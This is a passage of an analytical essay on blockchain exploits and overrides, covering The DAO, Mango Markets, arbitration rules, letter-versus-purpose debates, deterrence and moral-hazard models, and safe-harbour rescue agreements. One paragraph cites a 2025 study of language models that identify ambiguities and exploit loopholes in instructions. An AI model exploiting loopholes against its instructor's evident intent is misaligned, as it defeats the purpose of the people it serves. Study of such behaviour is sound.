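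The UK's Digital Dispute Resolution Rules are meant to suit both human arbitration and automatic dispute resolution. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technical experts, published them in 2021. Parties can adopt the rules with a short line of text, even inside the code. Human arbitrators aim to decide within 30 days, and may use a cryptographic key to move or cancel a disputed asset. Parties can stay anonymous to each other if they prove their identity to the tribunal. If an automatic process selects a person, a panel or an AI agent and carries out their decision on the ledger, the rules make the outcome binding. Kleros appears to fit that description, but the parties have to adopt the rules first, and a foreign judge could still object to how the jurors were chosen.

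Automatic payment also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a court later finds the procedure unfair, the escrow contract may already have paid Bob. Jindal Global University's *The Conundrum of Enforceability of Blockchain Arbitration* warns that reversing such transfers could become extremely complicated if smart contracts came to dominate the economy.

### A stranger who takes the money and leaves

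Arbitration depends on consent, whether or not the jurors hold tokens. Alice put her money in escrow, and Bob accepted the job on those terms. Someone who drains a lending pool has usually not agreed to arbitration, and the money is no longer in the contract for jurors to award.

A platform could publish terms under which every user agrees to arbitrate. These terms might bind the exploiter, though a court would first have to decide whether calling a function counts as accepting them. With a signed award, the victims could ask courts in many countries to seize the exploiter's property, but they would still need to identify the exploiter. A security council with a key to the contracts can act against an anonymous exploiter without consent, so platforms that fear exploits have generally preferred security councils.

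Alternatively, the code could hold money back long enough for a dispute. The DAO's 27-day rule did this by accident. If its contract had also let jurors redirect ether from a child DAO during that time, they might have returned the money without a hard fork, provided the attacker had not found a flaw in that function too. The jurors would have had to decide whether The DAO's terms gave the code precedence over every description of it, which the hard fork left unresolved. Few borrowers would accept such a delay on a platform like Mango, so jurors are most useful where payment is delayed anyway, such as until a freelancer finishes a job or the result of a bet is known.

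A large exploit would also need a different kind of jury. In the website example, a briber has to promise just over $40 per juror, or about $1,240 for the panel of 31 in the third appeal. That is reasonable protection for a $200 website but almost none for a $100 million fund. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, an online discussion of the design, notes that an attack on the system as a whole can be profitable if control over the rulings is worth a great deal compared with the market value of all PNK. A court for such cases would need jurors who could each afford to risk a large sum, and those people are more likely to have money in the platforms they judge.

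## Whether a permitted move can still break the rules

Anyone who rules on an exploit, whether juror, judge or validator, has to decide what the participants agreed to. If they agreed to the code as it runs, the exploiter followed the rules, and reversing the result changes the agreement. If they agreed to what the code's makers intended it to do, a move can break the rules even though every computer on the network accepts it. Lawyers argued about this problem for decades before blockchains existed, often using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

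### A truck on a pedestal

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Hart thought the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars, and a doubtful border, which includes bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He later called this feature of language its open texture. In his view, a judge has to make a choice in border cases, but anyone can see that the rule bans a car without thinking about the rule's purpose. Fuller asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the ban obviously didn't cover it, and that people can see this only by asking what the ban is for.

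Fuller used a rule's purpose to excuse someone who had broken its text, whereas an exploiter's opponents use purpose to condemn someone who complied with the text. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) illustrates the difference with a man who bans shoes from his apartment to keep it clean. A friend who tries on brand-new shoes there breaks the text of the rule but does no harm. Another friend, who walks in barefoot after standing in mud, complies with the text but dirties the floor. The DAO attacker resembles the friend with muddy feet. Criminal courts are much more reluctant to condemn someone who complied with the text, because defendants are entitled to fair notice.

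The DAO's split function produced a definite result for every caller, but that isn't evidence that anyone chose those results. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what happens in every case. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every case and describing even the foreseeable ones is expensive. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (a different Hart) argued that a crucial question is therefore who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover.

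When a paper contract doesn't cover a situation, the parties look for a clause, find none, and negotiate or go to court. Gaps in a program stay hidden because it computes a result even for cases nobody foresaw, and in practice the first person to find such a case decides what happens. Sklaroff notes in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that electronic data interchange, an earlier technology for automating contracts, inspired similar hopes in the 1970s of escaping the ambiguity of written language. Some vague terms are useful, though, because they take little effort to write and let the parties adapt when circumstances change.

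### What "Python" means

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, argues that even code has no fixed meaning of its own, because something outside the program's text has to determine what it does. In version 2.7.15 of the programming language Python, for example, the expression 3/2 gives 1, because dividing whole numbers drops the remainder. In version 3.7.1 it gives 1.5. Neither result is a malfunction, and which one is correct depends on what programmers and users have agreed to call Python. A blockchain's operators likewise agree on a version of its software, and by changing it they can change what every contract on the chain does.

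The DAO's terms referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", but since July 2016 two chains have fitted that description, and the same address has different results on each. Grimmelmann cites the legal scholar Adam Kolber's argument that people who agreed to follow the code in a broad sense also agreed to the possibility of a hard fork.

This argument is a good answer to the complaint that the fork broke the code's rules, but it is much less help in showing that the exploit broke them. On 17 June 2016 there was only one Ethereum, and every computer running it got the same result from the split function. The ambiguity appeared five weeks later, when people changed the software because they already thought the withdrawals were wrong. The argument would also apply to a fork that took coins from an honest owner.

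Grimmelmann's argument applies more directly where code relies on facts about the outside world. He discusses a New York case about a contract for 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken. The buyer expected young birds suitable for broiling and frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The judge found evidence on both sides and ruled against the buyer, who had the burden of proof. If a smart contract had handled the sale, an oracle would have reported whether chicken had arrived, and the program would have accepted the report.

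On Mango, "price" likewise meant the figure its oracle reported. The lenders presumably cared about what the collateral would fetch in a forced sale. For most assets that amount is close to the oracle's figure, but for Eisenberg's position the two were far apart.

### The description people relied on

Users who don't read the code depend on somebody's description of it. *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity* (2020), an article by the US law firm Porter Wright, argues that courts will probably hold the parties to their understanding of how the code was supposed to work. It compares code to a foreign language. In an English case from 1582, a man named Thoroughgood signed a deed after a stranger had misdescribed it to him, and the court treated the deed as void. The article also gives the example of a vending machine that advertises two sodas for $1 and delivers one. The seller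 has broken the contract, even though the machine works as built.

The DAO is a difficult case for this argument because its terms warned investors, in ordinary English, not to rely on descriptions of the code. An investor who read the warning can hardly claim that a description misled them, and courts often hold people to terms they accepted without reading. Porter Wright infers from the fork that something outside the code defined the parties' rights, but the fork is mainly evidence of what people thought in July, two months after they had agreed to the terms.

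Users of the same smart contract may have agreed to different terms. In *Rensel v. Centra Tech*, a case the article describes, a company's website required buyers of its tokens to accept an arbitration clause. Rensel bought his by sending ether straight to the smart contract, so the clause did not bind him. An exploiter who writes a program to call a contract directly is probably not bound by the website's terms either, while customers who use the website are. According to Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, scholars still disagree about whether code is comparable to a contractual writing.

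### The strict reader's objection to purpose

Strict readers distrust purpose because anyone can invent one afterwards, as someone did for the repeated payments in a letter written in the DAO attacker's name. Participants also have different purposes. Slock.it wanted a source of funding for projects, including its own. Many investors wanted a profit, and some presumably wanted to see whether an organisation could run on "unstoppable code". That last purpose arguably favoured letting the attacker keep the ether. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* describes the same difficulty with statutes. Legislators may have no intention on a point, conflicting intentions or hidden ones, but they all voted on the same text.

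The philosopher Frederick Schauer, whose work Struchiner and colleagues summarise, adds that applying the text is quicker and cheaper, and that judges who look for the best outcome in every case may make more mistakes overall than judges who follow the words. Katz found some experimental support for the worry about bias. In his test of 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, sympathy for one side influenced participants less when he told them to follow a law's plain meaning than when he told them to consider its intention or policy. Bias is relevant to The DAO because several people who shaped the response to the exploit had invested in the fund or lent it their names.

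These are good reasons not to let a judge enforce one participant's purpose against the others, but they are weaker reasons not to enforce a purpose that all the participants shared. Slock.it, the profit-seekers and the experimenters all needed the fund to pay each departing member only once, because otherwise it could not keep its money long enough to invest any.

### How ordinary people judge letter and spirit

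Psychologists have asked people whether someone who respects a rule's text but defeats its purpose has broken the rule. Struchiner and colleagues gave 200 volunteers stories about four rules, including the bans on shoes and vehicles. The volunteers said the rule had been broken in 62% of cases that violated only the text, but in 22% of cases that, like an exploit, violated only the purpose.

The researchers had earlier asked 272 people about a restaurant that banned dogs to prevent a nuisance. Of these participants, 90% said that a dog so quiet it passed for a toy broke the rule, while only 27% said the same of a robot dog, which participants considered far more annoying.

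Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, reports the same preference for the letter in a survey experiment across 15 countries, though its strength varied a lot between them. The studies had 5,794 participants. Legal experts favoured the literal reading more strongly than laypeople. So did people playing a game in which two players earned money by giving the same answer without communicating, apparently because the literal meaning was the easiest answer to agree on. Kleros similarly pays its jurors for agreeing with each other, which might push them towards the letter as well.

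The way the researchers put the question also affects the answer. In another experiment by Struchiner and colleagues, with 364 people, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule:

| | Violated only the text | Violated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Also asked about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

People seem reluctant to say that someone harmless broke a rule unless they can separately say that the person did nothing wrong. Having that option hardly changed how they rated acts that violated only a rule's purpose, and those ratings stayed a little below the middle of the scale.

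Someone who follows a rule can still deserve blame, and experiments on loopholes measure how much. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, asked 55 adults about children whose parent had given them an instruction. In one story, a child told to put down a tablet sets it on a surface and keeps watching. The adults expected a child who used a loophole to get into less trouble than one who simply refused, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They also expected the parent to find the loophole funnier than a refusal.

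This leniency largely disappears when the loophole involves a moral wrong. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) compared 360 participants' responses to harmless stories and to stories about theft, betrayal and similar wrongs. In one story, a man takes a package from a neighbour's porch and a friend tells him to put it back. He does, and takes a different one. In the harmless stories, people expected refusal to cause 1.14 points more trouble than a loophole, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the moral stories, the gap was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 150 people, found no sign that they considered loopholes worse than refusal. The abstract of a later version of the paper adds a third experiment, with 453 people, in which moral context also affected judgments of blame, permissibility and offence.

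None of these experiments involved smart contracts, and most concerned instructions from someone with an obvious right to give them. If the results carry over, most people would say that the DAO attacker broke no rule and was about as blameworthy as an ordinary thief. This might explain why both "the code allowed it" and "it was theft" seemed obvious to so many people in 2016. It would also mean that a survey could not settle the dispute, because each side could cite the part of the answer that supports it.

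### Tax schemes, underarm bowling and other permitted moves

Other institutions have dealt with permitted but unintended moves for a long time, and they use quite different tests.

| Field | Test | When it is applied | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, under the UK's general anti-abuse rule | Could anyone reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action? | Afterwards, under a rule already in force | The taxpayer loses the advantage and may pay a penalty |
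| Contract, under the US duty of good faith | Did the party respect the common purpose and the other side's justified expectations? | Afterwards, mainly where the contract leaves room | Damages |
| Financial markets | Did the trader intend to create an artificial price? | Afterwards, by the trader's intent at the time | Fines, repayment or prison |
| Sport | Did the rules of the day allow the move? | During or just after the game | The result stands and the rule changes for future games |

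Britain's 2013 tax rule comes closest to dealing with exploits directly. Under it, one sign of abuse is that the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the legislation. But an arrangement that some reasonable people would defend is safe, and the tax authority must get an independent panel's opinion before acting. These limits answer much of the strict reader's objection, because an official cannot penalise someone merely for disagreeing about what Parliament wanted.

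The duty of good faith is of limited help in deciding whether a permitted move broke the rules. English law has no general duty of good faith, and American courts usually refuse to let the duty contradict an express term. The duty might have helped The DAO's investors if the code was only a means of performing the contract, but not if the code was itself an express term. A court would therefore have to decide what the participants had agreed to before it could apply the duty.

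Sport is the best model for people who want an exploit's result to stand. In a one-day cricket match in 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. Australia's captain told the bowler to roll the ball along the ground, which the rules allowed and which made hitting a six practically impossible. Australia kept its win, and the authorities then banned underarm bowling in one-day matches. Teams can accept this because they have lost only a match and will play again under the new rule, but a lender who has lost savings gains little from a fix that protects the next lender.

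However, sports officials sometimes enforce the spirit of a game immediately. At the 2012 Olympics, they disqualified eight badminton players who had tried to lose to get easier opponents later. The officials could do this because the players' code already required them to try to win. Tax authorities and financial regulators also rely on broad rules set in advance. A smart contract can have such a rule only in its written terms, and as Rensel's case shows, people who call the code directly may never accept those terms.

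### Four tests that give different answers

Someone who thinks that purpose counts still needs a way to establish it. Here is how four possible tests apply to the two leading cases:

| Test | The DAO | Mango Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Did the move defeat a stated purpose? | Yes according to the project's descriptions, but the terms gave those no force | Probably, though there was only a user guide and no terms of service |
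| Did the exploiter know that nobody intended it? | Almost certainly, judging by the program | Almost certainly, judging by the messages and the later public defence |
| Did it defeat other users' expectations? | Yes for the investors | Yes for ordinary depositors, less clearly for experienced traders |
| Would the parties have refused to allow it if asked? | Yes | Depends on how someone words the question |

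A stated purpose is the easiest of these to check, but the test benefits platforms that add disclaimers, as The DAO's makers could, and exploiters of platforms that publish little about their purpose. Mango had published so little that its depositors had little to cite, but that is no reason to think they cared less about getting their money back.

The knowledge test has some support from research on loopholes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), which studies AI systems, lists four abilities an agent needs to exploit a loophole, drawn from work by Bridgers and colleagues. The agent must represent its own goals, infer the other side's, recognise that the two conflict and notice an ambiguity in the instruction. A person who has done all this cannot claim to have innocently misread the instruction. But the Robin Hood group also knew that nobody had intended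 the repeated payments, so the rescuers would be at fault along with the attacker if knowledge were the only test. The test can also be too lenient. The programmer in the Singapore case passed a version of it, although no customer would knowingly have paid 250 times the market price for ether.

Asking what other users expected avoids having to determine what the exploiter was thinking, but someone has to choose which users count. The DAO's investors expected the fund to pay each of them once. Other people held ether partly because the Ethereum project had promised that nobody would interfere with applications. At Mango, depositors expected the collateral to cover the loans, but a professional trader who looked at the platform would have known that someone could push up the price of a rarely traded token.

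The fourth test, what the parties would have agreed to if asked, gives the clearest answer for The DAO. It is hard to think of an honest description of the exploit that investors would have accepted. The Mango trades are harder to judge. The platform's makers would have agreed that users may borrow against unpaid profits, because they had designed it that way, but hardly any depositors would have agreed to let a user borrow their money against a debt he owes to himself. Both descriptions fit what Eisenberg did, so the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded.

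Adopting the strict test from British tax law would reduce this influence. A move would count as a breach only if no reasonable participant could have accepted it, however fairly the exploiter described it. The DAO exploit would clearly be a breach. Eisenberg's loans probably would be too, but mainly because he held both sides of the bet. Someone who had merely noticed that Mango's limits were too generous and made a large bet against a willing stranger would have a much better defence.

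Even when it is clear whether a move broke the rules, the remedy is still open to dispute. If asked in May 2016, an investor would surely have said that a member could not collect the same share 30 times, but might well also have said that Ethereum's operators should not be able to take coins out of an account without its owner's signature.

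## How the prospect of override changes behaviour beforehand

Expectations about override affect behaviour before an exploit happens, although people usually argue about override afterwards, when the only open question is who gets the money. Someone who has found a flaw will consider the chance of keeping the proceeds. Builders may spend less on security if they expect a rescue, and parties who rely on a program to enforce a deal need to know whether its output will stand. A simple formula can describe each of these effects. The numbers used with the formulas illustrate how each effect works and are not estimates of its size.

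### Taking the money back is a weak deterrent

Suppose an exploit brings in *G* and costs *c* to prepare. With probability *q*, someone reverses it and also makes the exploiter pay a penalty *F*, such as a fine or time in prison. On average, the exploit does not pay if:

(1 − q)G − qF − c ≤ 0

Suppose an exploit yields 100 and costs 5 to prepare. Without a penalty, the probability of override, *q*, must reach 0.95 before the exploit stops being worthwhile, because an exploiter who fails loses only the 5. A penalty of 100 halves the required probability to 0.475. Courts can impose such a penalty, but freezes and hard forks can only take the money back. Reversing most exploits without ever finding the people behind them may therefore compensate users well and still leave a steady stream of attempts.

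Actual recovery rates are far below 95%. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a group of security researchers, cites a report by the firm Hacken that found 20% of stolen assets had been recovered as of 2023. If an exploiter took this as the chance of reversal, the penalty would have to be 375, almost four times the gain. The comparison is rough, partly because the 20% may include money that thieves chose to return.

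The response to a very large theft can be more effective. The thief who stole from Binance in October 2026 breached the exchange rather than using a move that a contract permitted, but faced the same calculation. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) puts the total stolen at $6.43 billion and cites the analytics firm Elliptic for the share frozen. With a 44% chance of reversal, the exploit in the example would still earn 51 on average without a penalty, and 7 with a penalty of 100.

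Exploiters can also lower *q* themselves. The Binance thief accepted a 12% loss to swap freezable dollar tokens for ether. If the swap had no other purpose, the thief must have thought a freeze was at least 12% likely, and the prospect of override cost the thief about $40 million. That money presumably went to other traders rather than to Binance. 品傳媒 reports that the thief also exchanged about 80% of the stolen SOL, Solana's currency, for bitcoin to avoid freezes.

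An exploiter can also avoid reversal by stealing small amounts at a time, which Singh and Chopra point out nobody could feasibly detect and reverse. Suppose operators reverse 95% of thefts of 100 but only 10% of thefts of 10, and that any theft costs 5 to prepare. One large theft earns nothing on average, while ten small ones earn 40. Operators have good reason to concentrate on large thefts, since Elem and Talmon find that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses that an override could have addressed. But an exploiter who knows this can keep each theft too small to attract attention.

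Even a quick freeze can fail for technical reasons. After the Balancer exploit of November 2025, the company Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's accounts on its blockchain within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker could still sign approvals that let an unfrozen account move the money, and 78.5% of it was moved out.

### Refunds and carelessness

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of a loss. Suppose a user or builder spends *e* on care, for instance by paying for an audit. An exploit that costs them *L* happens with probability *p(e)*, which falls as they take more care, and an override later returns a share *r* of the loss. They choose *e* to make this total as small as possible:

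e + p(e)(1 − r)L

If *p(e)* is 0.1 × exp(−*e*), the risk is 10% with no care and falls by about 63% with each unit spent on care. If *L* is 100, the best choice is *e* = ln(10(1 − *r*)), beyond which more care would save less than it costs.

| Share recovered | Care | Chance of a loss | Cost to the user | Cost including the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 1% | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 2% | 2.61 | 3.61 |
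| 80% | 0.69 | 5% | 1.69 | 5.69 |

A user who expects to recover 80% of any loss spends less than a third as much on care and faces five times the risk. The overall effect depends on who pays for the refund. If other users pay, as in a bailout, the total cost rises from 3.30 to 5.69. If the operators take the coins back from the exploiter, the cost to honest users falls from 3.30 to 1.69, even though exploits are more common. Moral hazard therefore seems a much stronger objection to bailouts than to reversals, although these figures leave out the cost of carrying out the override.

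A high chance of reversal should also deter some exploiters. If it cut the starting risk from 10% to 2%, users who expected to recover 80% would take no care, and the chance of a loss would be 2%. That is lower than 5%, but still twice the risk that careful users faced without an override.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai said that state-owned firms under socialism had a "soft budget constraint". The government covered their losses so regularly that managers had little reason to control costs. Builders who expect a chain to rescue their platform are in a similar position. They can launch before an audit is complete or set generous borrowing limits, and keep the extra business if nothing goes wrong. The effect is probably strongest for the platforms that matter most to a chain, since their builders have the best reason to expect help.

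The prospect of a refund may not make depositors much more careless if they could never judge the risk. Moral hazard is therefore mainly a concern with builders and professional traders, who can do something about the risk.

Builders often lose money even if every depositor gets a refund, because they tend to own the platform's voting tokens, whose price can fall after an exploit. Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer (2025), in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, studied 22 crimes against 14 DAOs between 2020 and 2022. They compared each token's price with the prices of tokens that had previously moved similarly. In 12 cases the crime caused a significant fall, averaging about 14%. They estimate the resulting loss of market value at more than $1.3 billion, almost three times the direct losses.

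Builders stay careful when an exploit would cause them losses that no override refunds. If a builder in the example expects to recover 80% of the direct loss, adding a loss of 20 on tokens doubles the best level of care to 1.39 and cuts the chance of an exploit from 5% to 2.5%. However, an expected rescue might support the token's price, and Kitzler and colleagues did not compare rescued platforms with those that were not rescued.

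Operators could also make a rescue depend on whether the platform had taken precautions. Elem and Talmon report that in January 2026 Friederike Ernst, a co-founder of Gnosis, listed a platform's audit status among the factors her team might consider before intervening. A builder who skipped the audit would then risk getting no rescue after an exploit. This works only if operators are willing to refuse help to a careless platform's customers, who may have done nothing wrong.

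### Penalties that hold a deal together

Override can also weaken agreements that don't involve theft. The prisoner's dilemma is again an example, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation (*R*), 1 for mutual defection (*P*) and 5 for defecting against a cooperator (*T*). Each player would exploit a promise by the other to cooperate unconditionally, so both submit programs that punish defection by defecting too.

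Now suppose an authority voids the punishment with probability *w*. The defector then gets 5, as if the other player had cooperated. Defecting pays wT + (1 − w)P on average, so cooperation holds only if:

w ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the limit is one half. A defector who expects relief a quarter of the time gets 2 on average and would do better to cooperate. If relief comes three-quarters of the time, a defector gets 4 on average and cooperation collapses. Something similar could happen if two firms each lock up a deposit in a smart contract, and a firm that breaks the deal forfeits its deposit to the other. That firm may ask a court to return the deposit. English courts, for example, refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

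Reversing an exploit has the opposite effect. Suppose one player finds a flaw that lets its program defect while the other program still cooperates. If an authority reverses the exploit with probability *q*, leaving both players with a payoff of 1, the player gains nothing by using the flaw as long as *q* is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is again one half. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes a similar case in which two cars at a crossing inspect each other's programs before deciding who stops. An owner could gain by altering a car to misread the signal, so the cars need some commitment to the rules of the game as well as to their moves within it.

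An authority therefore has to tell exploits from agreed penalties, and this gets harder as the temptation to defect grows. If *T* is 9 instead of 5, the authority must reverse at least 75% of exploits but void no more than 25% of penalties, so no single rate of intervention applied to all complaints would work. The complaints may sound much the same, since in both cases the loser says a program took more money than anyone could reasonably have expected.

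Protecting such agreements could bring large gains. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in any two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. This holds even when commitments are voluntary and the game is played only once. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Hiring one is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate.

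Another of their games shows how a sympathetic authority can leave both players worse off. If both fight, each gets 2. If one gives way, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. If a device picks with equal odds who must give way, each player gets 5 on average. But the player it picks would then rather fight and get 2. If players expect a court to release whoever is picked, neither can rely on the draw, so both fight and get 2.

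Some agreed penalties deserve less protection. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price has also made a conditional commitment, and Kalai and colleagues note that if all sellers do this, each does best by charging the monopoly price. An authority that voided the arrangement would destroy the sellers' cooperation, as the formula predicts, but the public would be better off because that cooperation comes at customers' expense.

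*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to players who hold private information and reveal it only under certain conditions. Voiding such an agreement afterwards could be especially harmful, because a court cannot reverse the disclosure of information as it can the payment of a deposit.

### Threats that a contract makes believable

Binding commitments can also serve extortion. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to remove some of their own future options, which can benefit the player by making a threat believable. A player who would never choose to carry out a harmful threat can deploy a contract that leaves them no other choice.

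In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give an extreme example in which one player has a coin and may hand it to a second player, who can then set off a nuclear war that destroys them both. Normally the owner keeps the coin, because the second player would not start a war over it. But if the second player first deploys a contract that starts the war automatically unless the coin arrives, the owner's best response is to hand it over.

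An authority that might block the threat helps the victim only if it is very likely to act. If the threatened harm is ten times as bad as losing the coin, refusing is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful override is above 90%. A contract that cannot be used to make the threat would be much safer than one that relies on an authority that intervenes only occasionally.

Designers can sometimes make a contract resistant to attacks that use self-executing strategies. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published designs for an escrow contract that holds a buyer's payment until delivery. In one, a seller can use such a strategy to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, so that the buyer loses a deposit. The other does the same job and resists every attack of this kind. But checking whether a design is resistant is computationally intractable in general. An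 efficient method exists for two players who can see all of each other's moves, which covers a simple escrow but not a market with thousands of users. Some harmful contracts will therefore get through, and courts may still need the power to void them.

### A promise to stay out

A chain's operators could promise never to intervene, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a promise like this is hard to keep. In its example, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If the government would never build dams there, rational people would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build in the flood plain and the government builds the dams.

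The government's best plan changes because its later decisions affect what people do earlier. Before anyone builds, refusing to provide dams keeps people away. Once people have built there, refusing can no longer deter them and would only leave them exposed to flooding. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises even if everyone agrees on the goal and officials fully understand the effects of their actions, so it does not depend on the government being weak or short-sighted.

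The same thing happens in the model of care. Before an exploit, operators who would have to fund a refund themselves want users to expect nothing, because users then spend 2.30 on care and the total cost is lowest. After an exploit, users have already chosen how much to spend on care, and operators find it hard to refuse an appeal from people who have lost 100. Users who foresee this will spend only 0.69. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes the same point about flood victims: the public may not believe a promise of no more bailouts.

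This is less of an argument against taking coins back from an exploiter, because honest users in the model gain from that both before and after the exploit. Kydland and Prescott's other example is more relevant to agreed penalties. Once someone has invented a product, it would be efficient to cancel the patent and let everyone make it, but an inventor who expected this might not have invented it. A penalty in a smart contract likewise provides most of its benefit before anyone breaks the deal. A court that considers the penalty afterwards can see one party's heavy loss, but not the other deals that people keep because they expect penalties to stand.

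Kydland and Prescott recommend binding rules over case-by-case decisions. A platform can go further than most governments by giving up the power to intervene. After StakeWise used its emergency keys against the Balancer exploiter, its team started a vote to renounce those powers. Giving up a key does not rule out a hard fork, so Ethereum's promise not to intervene depends on how hard it is to organise so many operators, and on its record of refusing requests since 2016.

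Giving up the power too early is also risky, as Balancer's users learned when its pause function had expired. Elem and Talmon suggest that the power should end only once a platform has met set security goals, such as a formal proof of its code or a long bug bounty that turns up no critical flaw. They also want emergency councils to require regular renewal. Such conditions could keep the power temporary without an arbitrary end date, though someone still has to decide whether the platform has met them.

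### Paying exploiters to return the money

When nobody can reverse an exploit, the victims often try to negotiate. On 10 August 2021, hackers took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains. Tether froze $33 million of it, and exchanges and miners received requests to block the rest. The next day, the hackers said they had always planned to return the money and had only wanted to expose the flaw. By 13 August they had returned $340 million and placed most of the remainder in an account they controlled jointly with Poly Network. The last of the money came back on 25 August.

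Poly Network offered the hackers $500,000 and a position as its chief security adviser. The cash was less than 0.1% of what they had taken, so it probably had little to do with their decision to return everything. They may have been sincere, or they may have realised that such a large and closely watched sum would be hard to spend. Their motive is unclear from this case, and hackers rarely return the whole amount.

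Euler, a lending platform, lost $197 million in March 2023 and had no administrator who could intervene immediately. According to Elem and Talmon, it recovered money by negotiating under heavy pressure. They do not count this as a success for governance on the blockchain, because bargaining decided the outcome.

If an exploiter already has the money, keeping it is worth (1 − q)G − qF on average, where G is the gain, q is the chance of reversal and F is the penalty if that happens. The exploiter should accept any reward larger than this. With a gain of 100, a penalty of 100 and a 40% chance of reversal, keeping the money is worth 20. A reward of just over 20 would therefore benefit both sides, because the victims would get back nearly 80 for certain instead of an average of 40. Some of this reasoning applies to the vote that let Eisenberg keep $47 million from Mango.

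If exploiters come to expect a reward for returning the money, this can revive exploits that the threat of override would have prevented. When the chance of reversal is 50%, keeping the money is worth nothing on average, so an exploiter who spent 5 on preparation loses that 5. But if platforms customarily pay 10% for a return, the same exploit earns a profit of 5. When Poly Network began to call its hackers "Mr. White Hat", security researchers similarly worried that other criminals might hope for the same treatment. Charlie Steele, a former FBI and Justice Department official, added that a private company has no authority to promise anyone immunity from prosecution.

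A bug bounty avoids this problem by paying people who report a flaw without using it. To persuade someone with no scruples, the bounty must at least match their expected gain from the exploit. With a penalty of 100 and preparation costs of 5, the bounty must be 55 if the chance of reversal is 20%, but only 15 if the chance is 40%. Credible override therefore reduces the bounty needed. After the theft, Poly Network opened a bounty programme with a maximum reward of $100,000, far too little to persuade someone who thinks they can keep $610 million. However, many researchers would report a flaw for much less than they could steal.

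### Permission to rescue

A bounty for reporting a flaw is of little use once an attack has begun. The Robin Hood group faced this problem in 2016, when its members could save The DAO's ether only by making the same calls as the attacker. Under a safe-harbour agreement, a platform gives such rescuers permission in advance. SEAL wrote a standard version that lets them take funds before an attacker can, but only during an active exploit. They must send the money to a recovery address the platform has chosen. A rescuer who breaks any of these rules loses the agreement's protection. According to SEAL, adopters include the trading platform Uniswap, Balancer and Polymarket.

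The agreement provides a public test for telling a rescue from a theft, which The DAO's code lacked. The test is based mostly on where the money goes, so nobody has to guess what the rescuer intended. Euler, which has also adopted the agreement, requires rescuers to return the funds within 72 hours and to verify their identity. Ordinary flaws still have to go through its bounty programme.

The rewards need careful limits. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives accounts readable names, set out its terms in *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*. A rescuer earns 10% of the recovered funds, up to $250,000, and has to give a name. The rescuer must return everything first and receives the reward after a check, so they cannot use the money as leverage as Eisenberg did.

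SEAL is nearly right to argue that the worst case under the agreement is no worse than having no agreement, but a dishonest rescuer could use one account to secretly start an attack and another to collect a reward for stopping it. The cap and the identity check make this unattractive on ENS, since the person would risk prosecution for at most $250,000. Under the cap, someone who rescues $100 million earns only 0.25%, which seems low for urgent and difficult work, although many rescuers have worked without any promise of payment.

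Automated rescue could matter more than the size of the reward. Many attackers place their exploit program on the blockchain before running it. *BACKRUNNER* (2024) describes software that uses this gap to copy the program, redirect its proceeds and run the copy first. In tests on 54 past attacks, it produced a working rescue for 38. The researchers estimate that it could have saved $114 million over a year and a half. However, the attackers in these tests did not expect automated rescues. Some programs in the sample left no gap because they carried out the whole exploit in the same step that placed them on the blockchain. More attackers would presumably do this if automated rescues became common.

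### Prices after forks and attacks

Market prices might show whether users welcome or fear the prospect of override. If users value finality highly, a chain's currency should fall when its operators reverse a transaction, or even when they acquire the power to do so. Researchers have studied several related events, but none is a good substitute for an override.

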